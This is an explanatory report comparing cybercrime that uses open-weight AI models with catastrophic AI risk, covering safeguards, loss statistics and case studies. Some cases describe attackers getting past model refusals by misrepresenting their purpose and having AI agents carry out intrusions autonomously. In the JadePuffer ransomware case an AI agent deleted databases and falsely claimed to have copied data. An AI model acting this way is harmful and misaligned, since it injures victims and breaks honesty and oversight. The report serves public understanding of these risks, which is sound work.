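# How cybercrime with open-weight AI models compares with catastrophic risk from advanced AI

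## What are open-weight models, and which harms are being compared?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Many of the best-known chatbots run on closed models, whose developers keep the weights and let other people use the models through a website, an app or a paid connection. Companies, universities and hobbyists use open-weight models for ordinary work, and some criminals use them for fraud, extortion and breaking into computers.

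Governments and researchers also worry about much larger harms from advanced AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Cybercrime already has victims and measurable losses, while these larger harms are still possibilities. Rules that make developers liable for misuse, or that limit who may obtain a model, are relevant to both kinds of harm.

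### Weights, and two ways of using a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, where every connection between two units has a strength. These strengths are called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. During training, the network works through a vast number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes out closer. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from rules programmers write by hand. The developer ends up with essentially a very large file of numbers and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. Producing that file for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing.

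Customers of a closed model don't receive its weights. They send requests to computers that the developer controls, and the model runs there. The developer can inspect, block or record those requests, or close a customer's account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on a private machine without sending anything to the developer. Some models are available both ways. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, sells access to its Kimi K3 model as a service and also released the weights in July 2026, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported.

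Developers can release a model in several ways that fall between fully private and fully public. They may offer only an app, let other companies' software send requests to the model, or let customers train it further on the developer's own computers. Publishing the weights gives outsiders more access than any of these. Publishing the training data and training code as well gives them still more, but few developers do it. Without the data and code, outsiders can run and alter an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. In news coverage, "open source" usually means open-weight, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains this usage.

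Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but few people own a machine that can run them, which isn't a barrier for smaller models. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, is a download of more than 600 gigabytes. One hobbyist ran a compressed version on a personal computer and got half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second. High-end personal computers are becoming more capable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model of 816 billion weights that runs on a top-range Apple desktop computer. Most users of the biggest models still rent machines or go through a hosting company, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

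### Who publishes weights, and what others gain

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Their models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to figures that Xinhua cited in July 2026. Most of the table below comes from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of releases by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. The figure for Alibaba's model comes from Xinhua's report.

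| Developer | Country | Recent model | Number of weights | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | November 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Open release announced July 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Multimodal model | 1 trillion | October 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | October 2026 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 770 billion | November 2026 |
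| Z.ai | China | GLM (August version) | 320 billion | August 2026 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron vision-language model | 120 billion | October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | November 2026 |

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also released the open-weight models R1 and V4. OpenAI mostly sells closed models but published two open-weight ones, the gpt-oss pair, in August 2025. Z.ai released its August model under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, while Moonshot, Mistral, Meta and Tencent use their own licences. Licence terms constrain companies that have something to lose in court, but they probably won't deter extortionists.

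A developer may have good commercial reasons to give away such an expensive product. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that open weights could allow Kimi K3 to be used well beyond Moonshot's own data centres and help the company compete with American rivals that keep their weights private.

For everyone else, the first attraction of open-weight models is control. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own premises, so patient or customer data never leaves the building and no supplier can alter or retire the model. The owner can also adapt it. Wu (2026) reports in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a Chinese-language survey for Xinhua, that Harvey, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers, spent about two months training Kimi K3 further on legal work. The resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many of Harvey's general legal tasks as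 the original.

Lower cost is another benefit of open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, compared prices on security tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The tasks tested hacking skill, so criminals can save money too.

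Open weights also help independent researchers. Some safety research, including attempts to work out what goes on inside a model, needs the weights themselves and cannot be done through a service that returns only answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed outside researchers to study a model close to the frontier.

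### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers of closed models stack several safeguards on top of one another, and most of them work only while the developer controls access.

Filters are separate programs that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives, and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, so anyone who intends harm can run the model without it.

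Monitoring means watching how customers use a model, for example to spot a fraud operation by its pattern of requests. A developer can't monitor a private copy this way because the copy sends it no traffic. Tse and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as tracking altered versions that people post publicly, or inferring likely abuse from what happens on comparable closed services. They concede that these do not let the developer see how private copies are used.

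Identity checks and bans depend on accounts, and a downloaded file has no account to close.

Developers also lose the ability to fix or withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's own open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not roll back in the same way. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

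Refusals are different because developers train them into the model's weights, so they travel with every copy. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues, so a criminal does not need the skill to alter a model. Even intact refusals may do little to prevent misuse. AISI found that they hardly impeded its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) relays Meta's assurance that its model had extra safety training before release. This kind of safeguard may restrain an ordinary user, but it will not stop a determined one.

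Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that people still get them to produce harmful answers at a high rate. Thieves could also in principle steal their weights, although no confirmed case was public as of December 2025. But the developer of a closed model can still notice a failure and respond.

The most durable known safeguard for open-weight models is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. The model then never acquires the knowledge, so there is nothing for later users to reactivate. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Even where filtering works, a user can supply the missing information when using the model. Filtering is also unproven against cybercrime, which is already happening. The encouraging results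 come from biology, where dangerous knowledge is fairly easy to separate from the rest. Breaking into a computer system takes much the same skills as defending it, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack without removing the ability to defend.

The remaining decision is when to publish the weights. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to a wider group through its own service, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this lets a developer find problems while it can still act on them, but it offers no protection once the weights are released.

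### Near-term cyber misuse and catastrophic risk

Near-term cyber misuse is the use of already widely available models to commit hacking, extortion or online fraud. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a single event or linked series of events kills many people or does damage on a national or global scale.

"Many people" is vague, and legislators have had to pick numbers. California did so in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a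 single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

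The details exclude many harms. If criminals used a model to defraud 400 companies of $5 million each in separate schemes, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The second condition also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs from start to finish with a model's help, however large the damage. Information that a model supplies does not count if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The law also covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which excludes many open-weight models. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

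Those findings also describe two routes to catastrophe, deliberate misuse and loss of control. In deliberate misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the model helps. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, so harm can occur without anyone wanting it. Publishing weights affects misuse most directly, because it gives people who would misuse a capable model access to it without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release raises the risk of loss of control more than closed release does, and they leave it out of their list of risks that openness amplifies. They commit to adding it if evidence appears. Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the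 abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

Two hypothetical cases show how widely the harms can differ. In the first, a gang uses a downloaded model to help it break into a furniture maker's computers, then demands money for the stolen files. Crimes like this are common enough for insurers to price. The loss falls on one company and its customers. Investigators can examine what happened, and the company can restore its systems from backups, though it cannot make leaked files secret again. In the second case, a group uses expert-level help from a model to make and release a disease that spreads from country to country. This might happen once in a century, or never. It could kill millions of people, and no recovery plan could undo those deaths.

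The evidence for these harms also differs. Bengio and colleagues describe robust observations for some harms, including those involving cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Even for AI-assisted crime, where cases of fraud and blackmail are well documented, there is little systematic data on how common and severe they are.

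The categories can also overlap. In a variant of the first case, the gang breaks into a company whose software hundreds of hospitals depend on. The motive is still money and the model is the same, but wards lose their records and equipment, and patients die in large numbers. That is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether it counts as one under SB 53 depends on how closely the gang supervised the model. The attack meets none of the three conditions if the gang directed every step, but it meets the second if the model carried it out with no meaningful supervision.

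## How much do breaches and online crime cost, and how much is traced to AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime from individuals and companies. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses were 26 percent higher than in 2024. Of the 2025 complaints, 22,364 (about 2.2 percent) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about $893 million (4.3 percent) of the losses. The FBI had not tracked AI in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether its share is growing.

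### Most AI-linked losses are investment fraud

The average loss was about $39,900 for a complaint that mentioned AI and about $20,700 for complaints in general. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can take. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, at about $118,500 a complaint, and it makes up nearly a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Without it, the AI average falls to between $14,500 and $18,200, against $13,100 for complaints in general. This is a range because the FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, leaving 8,868 complaints and $95 million unassigned.

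The table compares AI-linked losses with all reported losses for some of the main types of crime.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email scams | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Theft or leak of personal data | $1,315 million | $19 million | 1.4% |
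| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Data breaches at organisations | $435 million | $4 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-linked losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target, or who post fake videos of celebrities and executives recommending an investment. Victims then send the money themselves. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-linked losses, or about two fifths.

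Hacking accounts for very little of the $893 million in AI-linked losses, most of which came from scams. The FBI groups five kinds of crime as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and hijacked phone numbers. In complaints that mention AI, losses from these five add up to $6.3 million, or 0.7 percent of the total. Some business email scams and thefts of personal data also begin with a break-in. Including all losses from those two categories would raise the figure to about $55 million, or 6 percent.

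The $893 million may be too high. The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not there is evidence that the criminal used it. A complaint about a fake fund that promised AI-driven trading would count, even if the scammer wrote every message without AI. So would a complaint from someone who wrongly suspected that a voice on the phone was synthetic.

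The FBI's figure may also be too low, since a victim doesn't notice a good fake. Investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", but this is true only if every labelled complaint really involved a criminal using AI, which the FBI's definition doesn't require. Undercounting is probably the larger error, because fraud takes so much writing and chatbot text is so cheap, but the complaints alone can't confirm this.

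The FBI recorded no losses for the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI, but that figure is particularly misleading. Its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims give no amount. Recorded losses for all 3,611 ransomware complaints came to just $32 million, a total the FBI calls artificially low.

### How attackers get into organisations

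Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is a better guide to attacks on organisations. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, pools anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and firms that investigate attacks for their clients. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data without authorisation. The cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, although Verizon's own summary gives the period as October 2024 to November 2025.

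Verizon found that attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches, excluding those that came from an employee's mistake or misuse. They used phishing, or deceptive messages, in 16 percent and misused login details in 13 percent. Another 6 percent began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. Stolen logins had been the most common way in throughout the 19-year history of Verizon's report.

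Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent a year earlier. But 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Smaller ransoms don't necessarily mean less damage, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and may lose weeks of business.

These percentages cover only the cases that Verizon's contributors saw. They probably leave out companies that kept their breaches quiet, and they can't be converted into a total cost.

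### Did AI cause the 31 percent?

Many people saw the 31 percent figure presented as a statistic about AI. Verizon wrote in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that nearly a third of breaches start with exploited vulnerabilities "in an AI world". David Shepardson of Reuters then wrote that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. A later version of his story, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, refers only to software flaws, but the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had already carried the original wording. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credited AI with helping hackers in 31 percent of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, repeated this claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread.

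The headline is wrong because Verizon's 31 percent includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. The data end in autumn 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. That model's ability to find and exploit flaws caused widespread alarm. Verizon acknowledges in the same press release that its data predate the latest frontier models.

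Slow patching, the delay in installing fixes for known flaws, explains the rise better than AI does. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that a US government list identifies as exploited by attackers, down from 38 percent the year before. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers also attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI.

AI could still have contributed. Verizon warns that attackers use it to exploit known flaws within hours, where they once took months, which makes slow patching riskier. Its evidence on attackers' use of AI comes partly from Anthropic's study of misuse, which *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes in more detail. Most of that use was for familiar methods, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques. Verizon also cautioned,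 as Shepardson reported, that rapid progress in AI might already have made this assessment obsolete. AI could well have a larger role in breaches from 2026, but that role can't be determined from the 31 percent figure.

### What a breach costs, and what victims pay

The most quoted source on the cost of breaches is an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out with IBM's sponsorship. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12 percent more than a year earlier. In the United States the average was $11.5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The survey covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Its averages are much larger than the average loss in an FBI complaint, partly because they include detection work and lost business, and partly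 because many of the FBI's complainants are private individuals with less to lose.

In its press release for the survey, IBM (2026) described one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, 56 percent more than the year before. Most involved deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person) or malicious software made with AI's help. IBM put their average cost at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

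The $1 million difference doesn't measure how much AI adds to the cost of a breach, because the lower figure is an average over all breaches, not only malicious ones carried out without AI. The AI-driven attacks were also concentrated in finance and energy, where breaches of all kinds cost an average of $6.3 million and $5.2 million. The web page for IBM's full report also gives $6 million as the average cost of a much narrower kind of attack, in which someone extracts private training data from a company's own AI model. The two averages may happen to match, or one description may be wrong. IBM sells security software, including AI tools for defenders, so it has a commercial interest in how companies interpret these numbers.

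IBM's one in four and the FBI's 2.2 percent measure different things. IBM's share covers malicious breaches at organisations, which may have specialists to investigate what happened. The FBI's share covers every kind of online crime, including undelivered purchases, and depends on whether the person complaining mentioned AI.

The main source for ransom payments is Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It estimates that victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than the $892 million they paid in 2024 (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). Later revisions may erase that decline. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and if the 2025 figure rises by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, slightly above the 2024 total. Estimates of this kind tend to start low. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing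 firms report only payments they can link to crime with more than 99 percent accuracy, so they miss many real ones.

The number of ransomware victims rose by 50 percent in 2025, while the share who paid fell from 63 percent to 29 percent, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Verizon similarly found that 69 percent refused to pay. Chainalysis's median ransom rose by 368 percent to nearly $60,000, whereas Verizon's was more than twice as high and falling. The two datasets probably cover different victims, since companies that hire investigators or carry cyber insurance are likely to be larger than those that don't.

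### Which model, and would the crime have happened anyway?

None of these datasets records which model a criminal used. The FBI counts mentions of AI, IBM relies on what breached companies reported, and Chainalysis tracks payments. Verizon's evidence on how attackers use AI is separate from its count of breaches. Even a thorough investigation may not identify the model, because the text of a fraudulent email seldom reveals whether an open-weight model, a closed model or a person wrote it. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the request, but the developer of an open-weight model receives no record of what private copies produce. Evidence about named models therefore comes disproportionately from closed services, regardless of which kind criminals prefer.

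The datasets also can't show how much would have been lost without AI. If a gang used a chatbot to defraud 100 people of $10,000 each, and the victims mentioned AI in their complaints, the FBI would record $1 million in AI-related losses however much the chatbot contributed. AI would be responsible for only $200,000 of that if the gang could have fooled 80 of the victims with messages it wrote itself, but for the full $1 million if the gang would never have started without a chatbot. And if the gang used an open-weight model but could have done just as well with a closed one, the availability of open weights would have made no difference to the loss.

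Police could narrow this gap by recording any AI models they find when they seize a criminal's computer. Estimating how much crime AI adds is harder. Researchers would have to compare similar scams before and after a capable model became available, and separate the model's effect from other changes over the same period, such as better defences, new payment methods or a rise in cryptocurrency prices that drew in more investors.

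### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is seven times the AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025, so including or excluding this one theft could determine whether AI-related losses appeared to rise sharply.

Binance's investigation found that the attackers spent months on the intrusion and reached the devices of engineers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets with the help of a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The exchange had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets by October 31, which protects customers but doesn't mean the stolen assets were recovered.

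News outlets emphasized different causes of the Binance hack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) led with the interview, while *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) gave equal emphasis to the interviews and the AI tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributed the theft in its headline to employees' "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions.

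If a complaint about this theft mentioned the AI tool, it would meet the FBI's definition, and the entire $6.3 billion would count as AI-related. Under a stricter rule that counts only crimes in which the attacker supplied the AI, the amount might be zero.

Dividing the loss among its causes doesn't solve the problem. If the theft could not have succeeded without the fake recruitment, the tampered download and the AI tool, each was necessary for the whole $6.3 billion loss. Attributing the full amount to each would give a total of almost $19 billion.

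The AI tool may also have been unnecessary. IBTimes UK's *User Funds Are Safe!* (2026) reported that researchers had linked the theft to North Korea by October 30, though Binance had not confirmed who was responsible. If the researchers are right, a state-backed group that could spend months on one target might have found another way in and stolen the same amount from Binance without the tool.

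## What do criminals use AI for, and which models do they choose?

Crime statistics rarely record which AI model was used in an attack, but a company that sells access to a closed model can review its customers' requests. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published an analysis of such records in June 2026. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

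Automated safeguards and human investigators had flagged these accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts over the same year, but the researchers kept only the ones with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

### What banned users wanted from Claude

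Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. A typical user sought help with about 16 techniques, so the same user can appear in several of the table's categories.

| What users sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Developing tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
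| Disabling or tampering with security software | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The last row includes only 54 users who got Claude's help moving from machine to machine inside a company, but it matters because this activity means that a break-in is under way, whereas someone can write malicious software at home and never use it. Over the year, use shifted toward activity inside victims' systems. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that help with finding user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent, while help with phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

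Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user, including how clear their criminal intent was and how skilled they seemed. Another 35 depended on how much the model could contribute and how the user reached it, and the last 30 on actual or potential harm. The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

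Some of that increase may come from better detection, as the researchers acknowledge. The score also depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement, and Claude graded the users' technical skill, though removing that grade barely changed the ranking of users. More importantly, the score includes potential harm, so a rise in scores doesn't measure damage. The researchers also write that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. That is plausible, but the accounts were chosen for their detail, so the share of risky users among them can't establish it.

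The least skilled users attempted about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work that attackers once had to learn. That interpretation fits some of the cases below, although a user who asks for help with a technique doesn't necessarily succeed with it.

### Why Verizon's version sounds calmer

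Verizon's breach report includes an analysis of 793 users whom Anthropic acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data, then added a twelfth month for its own study. The two analyses cover nearly the same people, so they aren't independent evidence.

Verizon's figures are more reassuring. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that under 1 percent of the 793 users were rated high or critical risk. The typical technique already featured in 55 known pieces of malware. Verizon classed under 2.5 percent of techniques as rare, meaning they featured in at most one.

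All of this is compatible with the jump from 33 to 56 percent, because many users moved from low risk to medium and very few went higher. Almost everyone rated "medium or higher" was rated medium. Fewer than eight of Verizon's 793 users could have been rated high or critical. Anthropic's study has 39 more accounts, and even if all of them were high or critical, those two categories would hold less than 6 percent of the total.

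The figure for rare techniques measures novelty, not harm. A criminal who uses a familiar method on 50 badly maintained networks may do far more damage than one who invents a new method for a single target. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and expand what they already do, so defenders need to work faster but don't need a new kind of defence. That conclusion fits a period when organisations were slow to fix known flaws.

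There are exceptions, and they may become more common. In May 2026, after both datasets end, Google researchers reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to Security Buzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor*.

The number of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combines them. The user with the maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. This attacker differed in using a setup that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

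### Four attacks

That user was a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it was spying rather than stealing money. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in September 2025 and disclosed the campaign in November. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs as well as write them, against roughly 30 targets worldwide, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The group got into government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. Claude explored the victims' systems, broke into them and gathered data, while people chose the objectives and handled the final extraction of files. The group was vulnerable because it depended on a service that Anthropic could monitor and shut off.

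The security company Sysdig made the JadePuffer extortion case public on July 1, 2026. In *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig describes it as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent (a model set up to take a series of actions by itself) ran from start to finish. The agent locked 1,342 configuration records on a company's server, deleted entire databases and left a ransom note. When one step failed, it diagnosed and fixed the problem within 31 seconds.

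The extortion attempt was badly botched. The agent never saved the key needed to unlock the records, so the victim couldn't have recovered them even by paying. The payment address in the note is one that Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. If so, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to a working account, so Clark can't rule out that the attacker controlled it. The agent also claimed to have copied the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

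In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, cited the payment address and the unrecoverable data as reasons for doubt. These mistakes make JadePuffer a poor business model, but the victim still lost its data. Expel's own commentary, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), is calmer than Sysdig's. Sysdig couldn't see how the attacker had configured the agent, so nobody outside the operation knows which model it used.

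A young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He often gave them only vague instructions, and security researchers at OALABS who analysed his files found that the models supplied much of the expertise he lacked. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the models flagged his requests only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and that he got past each objection by misrepresenting his purpose.

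He was much worse at hiding. According to it-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*, he left complete records of his sessions on a server he had broken into, and the server's operator passed them to investigators. He had even edited his CV there, which revealed his full name and education. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low-skill prompts in Claude and Codex* reports that OALABS found no sign that he had sold the stolen data or used it for extortion.

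In January 2026 an attacker got into the office network of a municipal water utility in Mexico and used Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that might lead to the equipment that runs the water system, and helped with an attempt to log in. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached that equipment. But Claude had flagged as important a specialised system that the attacker may not have understood. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to physical danger, though there is no public evidence that the water supply was disrupted.

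Three of these four attacks used closed models, and the model in the JadePuffer case is unknown. Similar reports have accumulated since:

- Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records.
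- A suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations, as Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports.
- Russian-speaking criminals attacked seven companies with the help of Cursor, a commercial coding tool. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) recounts that they repeatedly told it they were doing legitimate security tests.

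### Attacks with DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Evidence that attackers also use open-weight models comes mostly from Asia. On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who used a DeepSeek model to carry out attacks autonomously and also carried out attacks by hand. Counting both methods, the hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets.

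The hacker did much better than the model. DeepSeek looked for weaknesses, chose targets and tried to break in without further instructions, but the targets' software configurations stopped it each time. Working by hand, the hacker took data from three organisations and gained the ability to run commands on 11 other systems. One target was a government body in Malaysia, which the hacker returned to repeatedly over several days.

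DeepSeek's agent then ruined the operation. When asked to share some files, it put the hacker's whole working folder on the open internet, where Unit 42's researchers found it.

Unit 42 considers the trend more important than the result. The model narrowly failed, but it sorted through possible targets in minutes, which Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours. However, all the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks, so the case is stronger evidence that hackers are trying to automate their work with DeepSeek than that DeepSeek has made them more successful.

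The folder is also rare evidence of how a hacker chooses among models. The hacker had set up access to Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three other Chinese families of open-weight models, but barely used them. Unit 42 thinks the hacker was comparing products, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). The hacker used Claude only for connection tests, and there were signs that the hacker had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such restrictions probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, which had few.

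The hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own online service rather than running a private copy of the model, so the attack didn't depend on anyone having published the weights. DeepSeek was in a position to detect the abuse and close the account, and a closed model with equally weak checks would have worked just as well.

A month later, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported wider use of DeepSeek by Chinese state-affiliated groups. The groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). This doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, since the groups might have had more staff or new orders. TeamT5 also couldn't always tell which model the groups had used.

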